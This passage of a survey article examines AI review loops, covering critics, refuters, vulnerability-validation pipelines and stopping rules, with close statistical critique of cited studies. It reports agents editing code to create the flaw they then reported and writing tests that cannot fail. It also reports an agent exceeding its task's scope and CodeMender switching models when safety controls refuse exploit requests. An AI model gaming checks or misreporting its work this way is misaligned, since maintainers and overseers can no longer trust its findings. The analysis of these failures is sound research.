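He then supposes that an expert working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI 65%. If the expert reviews the AI's draft, the expected share is the AI's 65% plus whatever the expert finds among the other 35%:

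0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

The expert and the AI together would therefore find 68%, 17 percentage points less than the expert alone. By the same formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself for this arrangement to match the expert alone. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, which does not fit his formula.

His remedy is to change who works first and who sees what.

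| Arrangement | Hazards found in the example |
|---|---|
| One expert alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, expert reviews | 68% |
| Experts analyse, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three experts and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Expert analyses first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The figures being compared rest on different conditions. The 88% is for three experts, and removing the AI from the formula hardly changes it. The 90% assumes that the expert working first has the full time. If managers cut that time to 60% as well, and the expert's share of hazards fell in proportion, the result would be about 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. With full time in both cases, working first still gives a better result, 90% against 70%. In this model, the order of work therefore matters only if the organisation also protects the expert's time.

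Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. The model also assumes that a reviewer with 30% as much time to explore finds 30% as many hazards, although people often notice the most obvious hazards first. The general concern has better support than the numbers. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But those were business tasks, and he calls for controlled studies of hazard analysis.

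The usual safeguard is to have experts check everything. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), experts review and classify every scenario before it can enter a certification document. This should catch false or irrelevant hazards, but it does not answer Siddique's objection, because the experts still start from the AI's list.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes an agent to help analysts estimate how likely nuclear plant operators are to make mistakes. The agent completes one small step at a time and labels each claim with its status, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required". It must stop if a necessary document is missing. Hildebrandt also proposes testing the agent on incomplete files, where the correct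 output is to report the gap. This would show reviewers what is missing, but only within the steps the method already includes. The paper gives a worked example but no measurements.

Agent review can also follow the order that Siddique prefers: a maintenance planner could list the hazards of the pump job before seeing any AI output, and then ask an agent to look for gaps. ChemTriage already keeps its two AI reviewers apart in a similar way. When an agent has written the procedure, though, the planner can't avoid seeing an AI draft. The best substitute may be to list the hazards from the equipment drawing and the job description before opening the procedure.

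## Code and software plans reviewed by a reviewer and a critic

Acting on a wrong review can be worse than having no review. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent 121 software issues to fix. The agent fixed 61% of them without a review, 53% after a review that described a false defect, and 93% after an accurate review.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) add a critic that checks the reviewer's report before anyone edits the code or plan. The design, also called Adversarial Review, did better than simpler ones at writing code. But its first version did worse than a single reviewer at reviewing other people's code, because the reviewer and critic agreed too easily.

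### The inner and outer loops

The artifact can be code or a plan for changing code. The generator, which Qiu and Gill call the main agent, writes it. The reviewer and critic then exchange text in an inner loop, during which nobody edits the artifact:

1. The reviewer reads the artifact and writes a report that ends in "approve" or "needs changes".
2. The critic reads both the artifact and the report. It considers whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees.
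3. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer writes a new report and a new critic reads it. This continues until they agree, for up to five exchanges.

The outer loop decides what happens to the artifact:

4. If the reviewer found no faults in its first report and the critic agreed at once, the process ends and the artifact passes.
5. Otherwise, the generator edits the artifact in answer to the agreed report, and a new inner loop begins on the new version.

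Keeping the artifact fixed stops the generator from "repairing" a fault that the critic might have shown to be imaginary.

Under the first-pass acceptance rule in step 4, an artifact goes back to the generator even if the reviewer and critic argue about it and conclude that nothing is wrong. The generator then has no particular fault to fix. Qiu and Gill reason that a finished artifact should need no discussion.

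Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose each agent overlooks the fault in a bad artifact 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would overlook it 16% of the time, but they run on the same model, so the true figure could be closer to 40%. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of sound artifacts, and the critic wrongly rejects 20% of the rest. Only 56% of sound artifacts would pass at the first attempt (0.7 × 0.8), and the generator would edit the others unnecessarily.

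For larger jobs, the agents go through both loops twice, first for the plan and then for the code. The generator's plan covers the cause of the problem, the proposed fix, the alternatives, the risks and the files to change. The generator may not write any code until the reviewer and critic have agreed on the plan. The instructions also list excuses the generator must not use, such as "This change is too small to review".

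### Six methods on 105 programming tasks

Qiu and Gill developed this design from a single pass, changing one thing at a time. They tested each method on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and used hidden tests to decide whether each program worked. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and prompted the reviewers to read the code without running it.

| Method | Agents | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
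|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-refinement | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Self-refinement and simple review made no visible difference. Qiu and Gill suggest that self-refinement failed because the same model wrote and criticised the code, and so made the same mistakes twice. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Adversarial Review also used one model throughout.

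In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the fifth method to use less computation than debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own. In Qiu and Gill's version, three reviewers judge the artifact without seeing each other's reports. Each accepts or rejects it, giving reasons and a confidence score. A "meta-reviewer" weighs the reasons and gives a single verdict. If it rejects the artifact, it sends the generator instructions for a revision. The process ends after at most two rounds.

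In the original tests on exam-style questions, MARS was about as accurate as debate and used roughly half as many tokens (pieces of words). On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS, using 7,903 tokens per question, and 47.5% with debate, using 17,083. It scored 43.3% with a single answer, using 677 tokens, so MARS added five percentage points but used almost twelve times as many tokens.

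Wang and colleagues also tried giving the reviewers personas, such as "conservative" or "aggressive". This lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons, partly because aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers and the arbiter sometimes accepted the criticism. Mixing models looked more promising. Answers by Mixtral 8x22b scored 46.4% when the weaker GPT-3.5 reviewed them and 44.0% when Mixtral did. This fits the idea that different models miss different errors, but with samples of 100 questions, the gap could be due to chance.

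The percentages in Qiu and Gill's table correspond to about 91 tasks solved by Adversarial Review, 86 by MARS and 81 by a single pass. The lead of five tasks over MARS does not establish which method is better. Even if Adversarial Review solved every task that MARS solved and five more, two equally good methods that differed on five tasks would produce a 5–0 split, in favour of either one, in one comparison out of 16. If each method also solved some tasks that the other missed, the evidence is weaker. One passage in the paper gives MARS's score as 85%, which would reduce the lead to about two tasks, but the differences given elsewhere match the table.

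The lead of ten tasks over a single pass is better evidence, but its strength depends on how many working programs the reviews broke. If they fixed ten programs and broke none, a split this uneven would occur by chance in about one of 512 comparisons. If they fixed 16 and broke six, it would occur in about one of 19. The published totals are consistent with both cases.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the critic. With one or two reviewers, the generator edited its code only once, whereas under Adversarial Review it could edit it again after a new review. A single reviewer with the same number of rounds might have closed part of the gap, but Qiu and Gill did not test this.

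### How the reviewer and critic agreed on bad reviews

Because the inner loop produces only a review, Qiu and Gill could also test it separately, on code that other people had written. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers review before accepting them, along with the comments that human engineers made at the time. Qiu and Gill used 100 of these and had GPT-5.2 judge which of the agents' comments raised the same issue as a human comment. They scored the agents by F1, which was also used for the PRISM laboratory plans. Here, both agent comments that match no human comment and human comments that the agent missed lower the score. An agent that made five comments, one of which matched one of three human comments, would score 0.25.

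Adversarial Review scored 0.457, the lowest of the four methods tested. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two independent reviewers 0.503. These scores are only a rough guide to quality, because a sound comment counts against the agent if no human made it. Kumar also checked only 30 of the judge's classifications, of which 25 were correct under the scoring rules.

In one pull request, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic should have challenged the weak ones, but it agreed with them all and added a speculative bug of its own. A later step turned each item into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The F1 score for this pull request was 0.250.

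In the second case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic objected, citing a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed. The reviewer responded with a confident argument about the file in general and cited no code. The critic then dropped the objection, and the final review left out the bug. Adversarial Review scored 0.286 on this case. MARS, whose reviewers cannot persuade each other to drop a finding, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

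Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. They blame the protocol, which rewards giving in because the discussion ends only when the two agents agree. Larger groups of agents can also agree on an error.

Language models also seem to yield easily when someone contradicts them. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then an opposing answer. The models were more likely to adopt that answer when it came as a user's reply to their own than when they judged the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made the reply more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. The comparison with a critic is imperfect because those models faced a user, not another agent. Each critic in Adversarial Review is also a new model call that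 reads the earlier exchange as text, which may be closer to judging two arguments side by side. If so, that format did not keep the critic from yielding in this case.

### Requiring evidence for an objection

Qiu and Gill kept the same agents and changed only their prompts. The critic could no longer simply disagree. It had to choose one of three verdicts, and each told the reviewer how to respond:

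- Agree: the reviewer keeps every reported fault as it stands.
- Disagree with evidence: the critic cites code that contradicts a reported fault, and the reviewer corrects or drops it.
- Disagree with a concern: the critic doubts a fault but can't cite code against it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the fault and keep it, or cite code that refutes the fault and drop it.

A confident tone should therefore no longer settle a dispute. The full prompt also tells the reviewer to include any bug that the critic says it missed. This instruction probably does the most to prevent the second failure, since it stops the reviewer from dismissing a new bug. But it doesn't require evidence, so it could also add more speculative bugs. The new rules don't directly prevent the first failure, in which the critic agreed with the weak concerns, because concerns the critic agrees with are still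 kept. The rules would help there only if the choice of verdicts made the critic object more often.

The revised version had the highest score, 0.533, but its lead over two independent reviewers was only 0.03. Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 pull requests, so the improvement may be partly due to fitting the prompts to those cases. They could have run a fresh test on the 250 other pull requests in Kumar's collection.

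Requiring evidence may also keep some real bugs from being reported. Of the 100 pull requests in Kumar's test sample, 20 were of a type where the problem lies in other files that depend on the changed code. The revised prompt asks the reviewer to cite code from the change itself, which may contain nothing to cite. The missing vent step in the pump procedure would raise the same difficulty. Showing the agents more of the project would give them more to cite, but all eight models Kumar tested scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code and outlines of the tests.

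Another way to limit a critic's mistakes is to restrict what it can do. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that can delete the reviewer's comments but can't add any. The reviewer can search the whole project, but the critic sees only the code change, so it may delete a comment only if the change contradicts it. This critic can't add speculation of its own, but it leaves in place any guess that the code change doesn't disprove, and it can't report a bug that the reviewer missed.

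Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 pull requests with 1,505 comments that experts had verified. With Claude Opus 4.6, 33.9% of the system's comments matched an expert's, compared with 7.2% for the review command in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same model. But the system found fewer of the experts' comments than Claude Code did, 20.0% compared with 28.9%. The two systems also differ in their search tools and in how they divide up the files, so it is unclear how much of the gain in precision came from the critic.

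CIVER checks a reported defect by editing the code instead of having agents argue about it. It generates a repair for the reported defect and an unrelated edit, and a trained model scores how well the report fits each version of the code. If the defect is real, the score should fall after the repair and stay the same after the unrelated edit. Song and colleagues report that this method distinguished defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs. On a broader set of review comments, it reduced false alarms only from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request.

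### Fixing real software

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, was a harder test of Adversarial Review. The agent has to find the cause of each problem in a large codebase and fix it, and hidden tests check the result. In the earlier experiments, a program enforced each step of the review. Here Claude Code followed written instructions on its own, which is closer to how a programmer would use the procedure.

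| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 71.6% (358) |
| MARS | 72.6% (363) |
| Adversarial Review | 75.2% (376) |

These results are for the first version of Adversarial Review, which did not have the new rules on evidence. Nobody has yet shown whether the version that wrote the best reviews also produces the best code.

The scores appear to come from one run per method, as a full run takes more than 300 hours. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary by running three other models on the same benchmark ten times in each of several configurations. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They estimate that detecting a real gain of two points takes about nine runs of each method.

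Their median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Adversarial Review led a single pass by 3.6 points and MARS by 2.6. If Claude's scores vary as much, two equally good methods would differ by at least 3.6 points in about one comparison in 11, and by at least 2.6 points in more than one in five. Adversarial Review also came first on LiveCodeBench, and the two results together make a real benefit more likely than either does alone.

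The method used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single pass. Qiu and Gill point out that no other method they tested used fewer tokens and scored higher, but this would be true of any method with the highest score, however many tokens it used. A more useful comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens, for instance to make several attempts. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the problems in one attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five attempts. To benefit from this in practice, the agent would need a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt.

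Two of the 500 problems show how the critic can help or do harm. The first concerned Matplotlib, a charting library. Clearing one chart in a group also erased the setting that hid its axis labels, so the labels reappeared. The single-pass agent and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines to restore the setting afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it. The generator then changed the code that erased the setting, and its patch of about 20 lines passed.

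The second problem, in the astronomy library Astropy, required a new option for writing tables to a file. A single pass added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user read a table separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The generator added a new reading function and removed a setting that other code relied on, and its code failed the tests. Neither the reviewer nor the critic had been told to reject requests for extra work. The new evidence rules would not necessarily have helped, because a concern can be well founded and still fall outside the task. Qiu and Gill propose a critic that also checks scope, and a version that skips the review when the task is easy.

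## Claims of software defects tested by agents told to refute them

In Adversarial Review, the critic was free to agree with the reviewer and often did so too easily. Refute-or-Promote, which Agarwal published in April 2026, instead tells agents to disprove claims that some code or technical standard contains a defect. A claim should reach the people who maintain the software only if the agents fail to disprove it and it then passes a practical test.

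A false approval passes on a claim about a defect that does not exist, which wastes a maintainer's time. An unnecessary hold discards a true claim, so the defect stays in the software until someone else, possibly an attacker, finds it.

### Why false reports outnumber real ones

Serious flaws are rare in widely used code, so even a fairly accurate search for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 functions contain a flaw, and that an agent flags 9 of those 10 but also 5% of the sound functions. It will make about 59 claims, of which only 9 (15%) are true. If a second agent, told to refute these claims, rejects 80% of the false ones and one of the true ones, about 18 claims remain and 8 of them (44%) are true. The second agent would have to reject about 98% of the false claims for nine in ten of the remaining claims to be true.

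These numbers are invented, but early measurements were close to the starting figure. An article on DZone, a website for programmers, describes a manual check of more than 400 findings reported by two coding agents running on models from 2025. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, reported that asking a model whether a flaw was real still produced very high rates of false positives. He recommended having the model supply evidence that an ordinary program could check.

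Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to investigate the reports they receive. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme to find flaws in important software, describes a "deluge" of poor AI-generated reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its own reports because they needed more time to write patches. Maintainers made a similar complaint to OpenAI, which promised in *Codex Security now in research preview* to report fewer and better-supported findings.

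### How a claim moves through the stages

Agarwal ran the process mainly with Claude models:

1. Search agents each examine part of the target and propose possible defects.
2. Adversarial agents try to disprove each candidate. In parallel, creative agents look for reasons why it might be real or more serious than it seems.
3. Fresh reviewers judge the claim without seeing the earlier discussion.
4. An agent runs the software to find out whether it behaves as claimed.
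5. A critic from another model family looks for mistakes that the Claude models share.

A human operator chooses the targets, passes material between the models and can overrule their verdicts.

The fresh reviewers have restricted context so that a persuasive argument does not sway them. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide for security teams, also recommends giving the reviewer the claim, the code and any test that the search agent wrote, but not the search agent's reasoning. The reviewer should start by assuming that the claim is false. Anthropic also found that search agents threw out true findings when they had to judge their own work, which is another reason to separate the two jobs.

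A reviewer can test a claim without seeing the argument for it, but it still needs the relevant facts. In Agarwal's work on the standard for the C++ programming language, several Claude agents confirmed a "defect" that the standard's designers had introduced on purpose. The only explanation was in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal. The adversarial review caught this mistake, but a refuter with only the text of the standard would have had little evidence that the design was intentional. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that supplies a different kind of fact, which is what an attacker could realistically do. Its reviewer plays that attacker, and a claim fails if exploiting the flaw would require access that no attacker would have.

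Testing a standard is harder than testing a program because a standard cannot be run. Agarwal instead submitted 587 small test programs to several compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can execute. If the compilers handled a program differently, at least one of them might be wrong or the standard might be unclear, and the text of the standard had to be checked to determine which.

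### Results of the 31-day campaign

The campaign covered seven targets, including encryption libraries, major compilers and the C++ standard. The agents proposed about 171 candidate defects, and the process rejected roughly 79% before anyone reported them. That leaves about 36, close to the number of findings Agarwal lists.

| Type of finding | Number | Status when published |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws with an entry in the public CVE catalogue | 4 | Three public, one still confidential |
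| Other security-related fixes | 8 | Listed as merged, but with a dispute over one |
| Errors in technical standards | More than 20 | One C++ correction accepted and five sets of editorial changes merged; a correction to an internet standard under review |
| Compiler errors | 3 | Reported to the developers |
| Failures to meet a US cryptography standard | At least 1 | Under confidential discussion |

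Outside acceptance is better evidence than another model's approval, because a maintainer who merges a fix has a reason to check it. Some findings in the table had not yet been accepted, and many of the findings were minor. Of about 20 confirmed errors in the C++ standard, 19 concerned the wording and one affected what the standard requires.

The 79% rejection rate is harder to interpret because it combines very different kinds of work. About 20 of the 23 candidates from the C++ standard survived, for example. Agarwal also calculated the rate after the campaign, during which the method kept changing. A settled version of the method rejected 25 of the 30 candidates it was used on (83%), but with so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

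To judge the refuters' accuracy, we would also need to know how many of the rejected claims were true. Agarwal did not measure this, but in one of the campaign's three best-documented mistakes, the agents rejected a true claim.

### Three unanimous mistakes

Another mistaken claim was that OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, responded differently to different kinds of altered message, which could reveal secret information. The campaign used more than 80 agents, and all ten assigned to review this claim endorsed it. A separate agent then compiled the library and ran three cases. The two that mattered gave identical results, so the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all relied on an assumption that was true of the original message but not of altered ones.

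Agarwal partly blames the failure on a habit carried over from the C++ work, where the agents could only reason about a text. They could have run the OpenSSL code at any time, but nobody had required it. Agarwal then made the test compulsory, and a second OpenSSL campaign under the new rules found a real flaw of moderate severity.

For wolfSSL, another encryption library, three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order, the order in which a number's bytes are stored. An adversarial agent that had not seen their work noticed the error. It also ran on a more capable Claude model, so either difference could explain its success.

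The rejected flaw was in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. The agents agreed not to report it because they thought an attacker would need to deliver an implausibly large file. Agarwal overruled them and asked another agent to look for other ways to trigger the flaw. That agent found that a file tens of thousands of times smaller was enough, and the flaw now has a CVE entry.

Unanimity was misleading in all three cases because the agents shared a premise. Suppose that each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of accepting a false claim. If their errors were independent, all ten would accept it about six times in a million. But if one false claim in 20 rests on a mistaken assumption that every reviewer shares, all ten will accept at least 5% of false claims, and adding more reviewers of the same kind will not lower that rate.

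Agarwal documents unanimous errors but does not count how often unanimous agents were right, so the evidence does not quite support the study's conclusion that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. Agreement probably still provides some information, but far less than one would expect from the number of agents.

The lcms2 case also shows a gap in the design. The compulsory test applies only to claims that survive the debate, so a true claim that the agents reject is never tested. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to confirm any claim the others have unanimously rejected, but has not yet tested this.

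### What one operator's campaign can establish

Agarwal ran the whole campaign alone while working a full-time job, and nobody has independently repeated it. The subscription cost about $250, or roughly $62 for each CVE entry, but this excludes the time of Agarwal, who knew the field well and states that no vulnerability was found without human involvement. A less experienced operator might have accepted the agents' verdict on lcms2.

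Agarwal also did no ablation, which would have meant removing one part of the method at a time to see what each contributed. In the first OpenSSL campaign, more than 80 agents produced no CVE entries, while about 15 agents produced two in a campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems. This is the most favourable comparison, but specialists have examined OpenSSL far more thoroughly, so libfuse may have had more flaws left to find. The libfuse work also came before the final version of the method, and the operator was learning throughout.

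The libfuse campaign provides some evidence for using a second model family. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found three bugs that Claude reviewers had missed, as well as errors in three of 19 proposed fixes. Extra Claude agents did not catch those errors. Agarwal did not try the reverse, with Claude checking Codex's work, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from using different models or from Codex being better at this job.

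In a separate trial, Agarwal used a reduced version of the method to solve five programming problems from SWE-bench Verified that no publicly recorded system had solved. The process included running patches against the benchmark's own tests, so this result does not isolate the critic's effect either.

### How deployed agents check their findings

Anthropic reports in a guide that, across the teams it worked with, adding a reviewer told to disprove findings roughly halved the rate of findings that no attacker could exploit. It also reports that false positives fell close to zero when the reviewer had to build a working proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw is real. This suggests that requiring a demonstration reduces false positives at least as much as having a reviewer argue against the findings. However, the guide gives no sample sizes or controlled comparison.

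Other deployed systems combine review and testing in similar ways:

- Codex Security, from OpenAI, first writes a threat model, a description of what the software trusts and where an attacker could reach it. It then looks for flaws and, where possible, tests them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no damage.
- CodeMender, from Google DeepMind, builds the program and tries to exploit the suspected flaw. In Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the company credits this step with reducing false positives but gives no rate.
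- Claude Security, from Anthropic, re-examines each result "to prove or disprove it", according to Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page, and adds ratings for severity and confidence.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system the internet infrastructure company built to check claims of software flaws. An ordinary program first checks that the files named in a claim exist. An agent then tries to disprove the claim, which is its only task, and it may not report flaws of its own. A different model later judges the surviving claims again, using information about how Cloudflare runs the software.

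Anthropic has published the most detailed results, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it at first gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that ends with a fresh agent checking whether each bug report is "real and interesting". Human specialists then check the most serious findings.

| Source | What was counted | Result |
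|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | False positive rate during the Codex Security trial | Fell by more than 50% |
| OpenAI | Findings with overstated severity | Fell by more than 90% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Firefox bugs reported by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed | 112 of 112 |
| Anthropic | Mythos findings rated high or critical that proved valid | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) |
| Anthropic | The same findings, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 of 1,752 (62.4%) |
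| Cloudflare | Candidate flaws that survived the first validation | About 12,057 of 20,799 (58%) |

OpenAI's figures show improvement but not how accurate the results are. A halved false positive rate could have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. Cloudflare's 58% is not an accuracy rate either, because the candidates that were dropped included duplicates and plausible claims that a person still needed to reproduce.

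The perfect score on Firefox depended on an external check. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program reads or writes memory it should not access. It almost never raises a false alarm, but it detects only this type of error. It would miss a missing password check, for instance, because that causes no memory error.

The result for 1,752 findings is the strongest in the table because six outside security firms did most of the checking. The model was better at finding real flaws than at judging their severity. Of the 1,752 findings, 1,587 (91%) were valid, but only 69% of those kept their high or critical rating. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaw, but the model's ratings look less reliable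 in the larger one.

Anthropic does not explain how it chose the 1,752 findings from the 6,202 that the model had rated high or critical. It withholds most details until the flaws are fixed, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected to this secrecy and found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches. At the time of the update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws and partly to overworked maintainers.

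### When the test is misleading

Requiring a test protects against persuasive arguments only if the test measures the right thing. In Agarwal's wolfSSL campaign, one test appeared to confirm a leak of secret data but had detected its own calculation instead. Cloudflare found that agents sometimes edited the source code to make an attack work, then reported the flaw they had created. Other agents wrote tests that could not fail. Cloudflare now runs every test on an untouched copy of the code, and agents must first state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses.

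Even a valid test may demonstrate something that does not matter. Anthropic describes a team whose findings had a false positive rate of 40% even though every attack worked. The developers dismissed those findings because the attacks relied on conditions that the project did not treat as a threat, such as an attacker who already controlled a trusted file. Another team, with a well-documented threat model, reported that 90% of its findings were exploitable. That figure comes from one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, according to the write-up of a talk by Yan (2026) in *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*.

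A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Anthropic warns that an agent may fail to produce a working attack even when the claim is true, because it lacks skill or the right equipment. But Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake. This rule keeps speculative findings from reaching engineers, but it must also discard some real flaws. Cloudflare softens the rule by letting agents request missing tools, such as a particular operating system, and repeating the task once a person supplies them.

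An agent's safety training can also prevent a test, since trying to exploit a flaw resembles an attack. Agarwal counted six refusals in about 940 tasks, all by the smaller of the two Claude models. If the safety controls on some Gemini models block such a request, CodeMender automatically tries another model. A refusal is not evidence of whether the flaw exists, so a system that counted it as a failed test would reject some true claims.

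None of these organisations knows how many real flaws its process rejects or never finds. Cloudflare declines to give a figure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a codebase. It reports that a single run of its early system found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found together. Checking the accuracy of that one run's reports would not have revealed the other half.

### Testing the repair

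Once a claim has survived, its test can also be used to check the repair. Anthropic recommends four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The patched program builds and passes a new test for the flaw.
2. The original attack no longer works.
3. The program still passes its existing tests.
4. A fresh agent attacks the patched code and looks for a way around the repair.

The existing tests matter because a patch can stop an attack by also blocking legitimate use. One team told Anthropic that its generated patches tended to be so restrictive that they broke connections with other services.

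*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's agent for finding and repairing flaws in code. Its critic compares the original code with the patched version and looks for unintended changes. Expert Insights' *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities* reports that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. Without the number of patches that the critic or the maintainers rejected, this total does not show how reliable the critic is. Google, Anthropic and Cloudflare still require a person to approve each patch.

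## When to stop: the rules that end a review loop

A software team can stop repairing a security flaw once the original attack fails and the program still passes its other tests. Written plans rarely come with such tests, so the designer of a review loop has to choose another stopping rule.

There are six main kinds of stopping rule, and many designs combine two or more.

| Rule | The loop ends when | Main weakness |
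|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | it has run a set number of rounds | The number has nothing to do with the state of the artifact |
| Reviewer silence | a review reports no faults | The reviewer may miss faults, or may never run out of complaints |
| Repeated clean passes | several reviews in a row report no faults | Every pass may miss the same fault |
| Stability | the text or its score stops changing | A faulty artifact can be stable |
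| Estimate of remaining faults | the estimated number left is low enough | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low |
| Error bound | the evidence keeps the chance of false approval below a set limit | The limit depends on knowing how often the checks are wrong |

Some designs also stop early in clear cases. ChemTriage stops as soon as a reviewer records a failed success criterion, and Adversarial Review passes an artifact at once if its first review is clean.

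### Fixed caps and silent reviewers

A cap on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop ends. PRISM allowed three rounds of refinement and CLAIRify ten. An easy case may need fewer rounds than the cap allows and a hard one more, so what the program does at the cap matters more than the number. The recovery system for process plants handed control to a separate safety system after five failed attempts. The usual practice, according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), is to return the loop's last output. In a safety review, that would mean approving the output because the rounds had run out.

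Some reviewers never stop raising objections, so waiting until they do is an unreliable way to end a loop, even if it seems more sensible. Shrivastava had one agent write answers to 60 questions and another criticise them, for up to six rounds. The critic could end the loop early by approving an answer, but never did.

Other reviewers stop reporting faults while some remain. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues report in *MultiVulnBench* that language models are nearly perfect at detecting a single security flaw in a file, but find a much smaller share when the file contains several. A short list of faults may therefore be incomplete.

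*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that ran for nine rounds. Claude agents audited 7,152 lines of written instructions, in eight files, for a system of seven other agents. The faults they found were corrected after each round. Over the nine rounds, the agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 faults.

If the loop had stopped at the first round with only one fault, it would have ended after round 6. Rounds 7 and 8 found five more faults, including three of the five that Calboreanu rated most serious. In one of these, an agent stored its priorities under the name "priority_score", while the next agent looked for "fix_priority". The second agent might have received an empty list with no error message.

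The late discoveries came late because the auditors read each file separately in the first two rounds and did not read all eight together until round 6. A reviewer has to read both files to find a mismatch between them. A clean review is therefore evidence only about faults that the reviewer had the material to find. For example, a reviewer who has no equipment drawing may honestly report nothing wrong with the pump procedure. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row, because a language model may find a fault in one pass that it missed in another.

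### Five clean passes for an Olympiad proof

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a stricter version of this rule for proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A model writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
2. A verifier, which is the reviewer, checks each step and lists critical errors and gaps in the reasoning.
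3. An optional further check removes reported problems that are not real.
4. The model revises the proof, and the verifier reads it again.
5. The pipeline accepts the proof if it passes five verifications, and gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an outside test, where each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The improvement is large, but it comes from the whole pipeline, including the rewriting, so it does not show how much the five clean passes added. Huang and Yang did not measure how often the verifier was wrong. Their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed.

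Some invented numbers show why repetition is attractive. Suppose that each pass catches a flaw 70% of the time and that the passes are independent. The chance that all five miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

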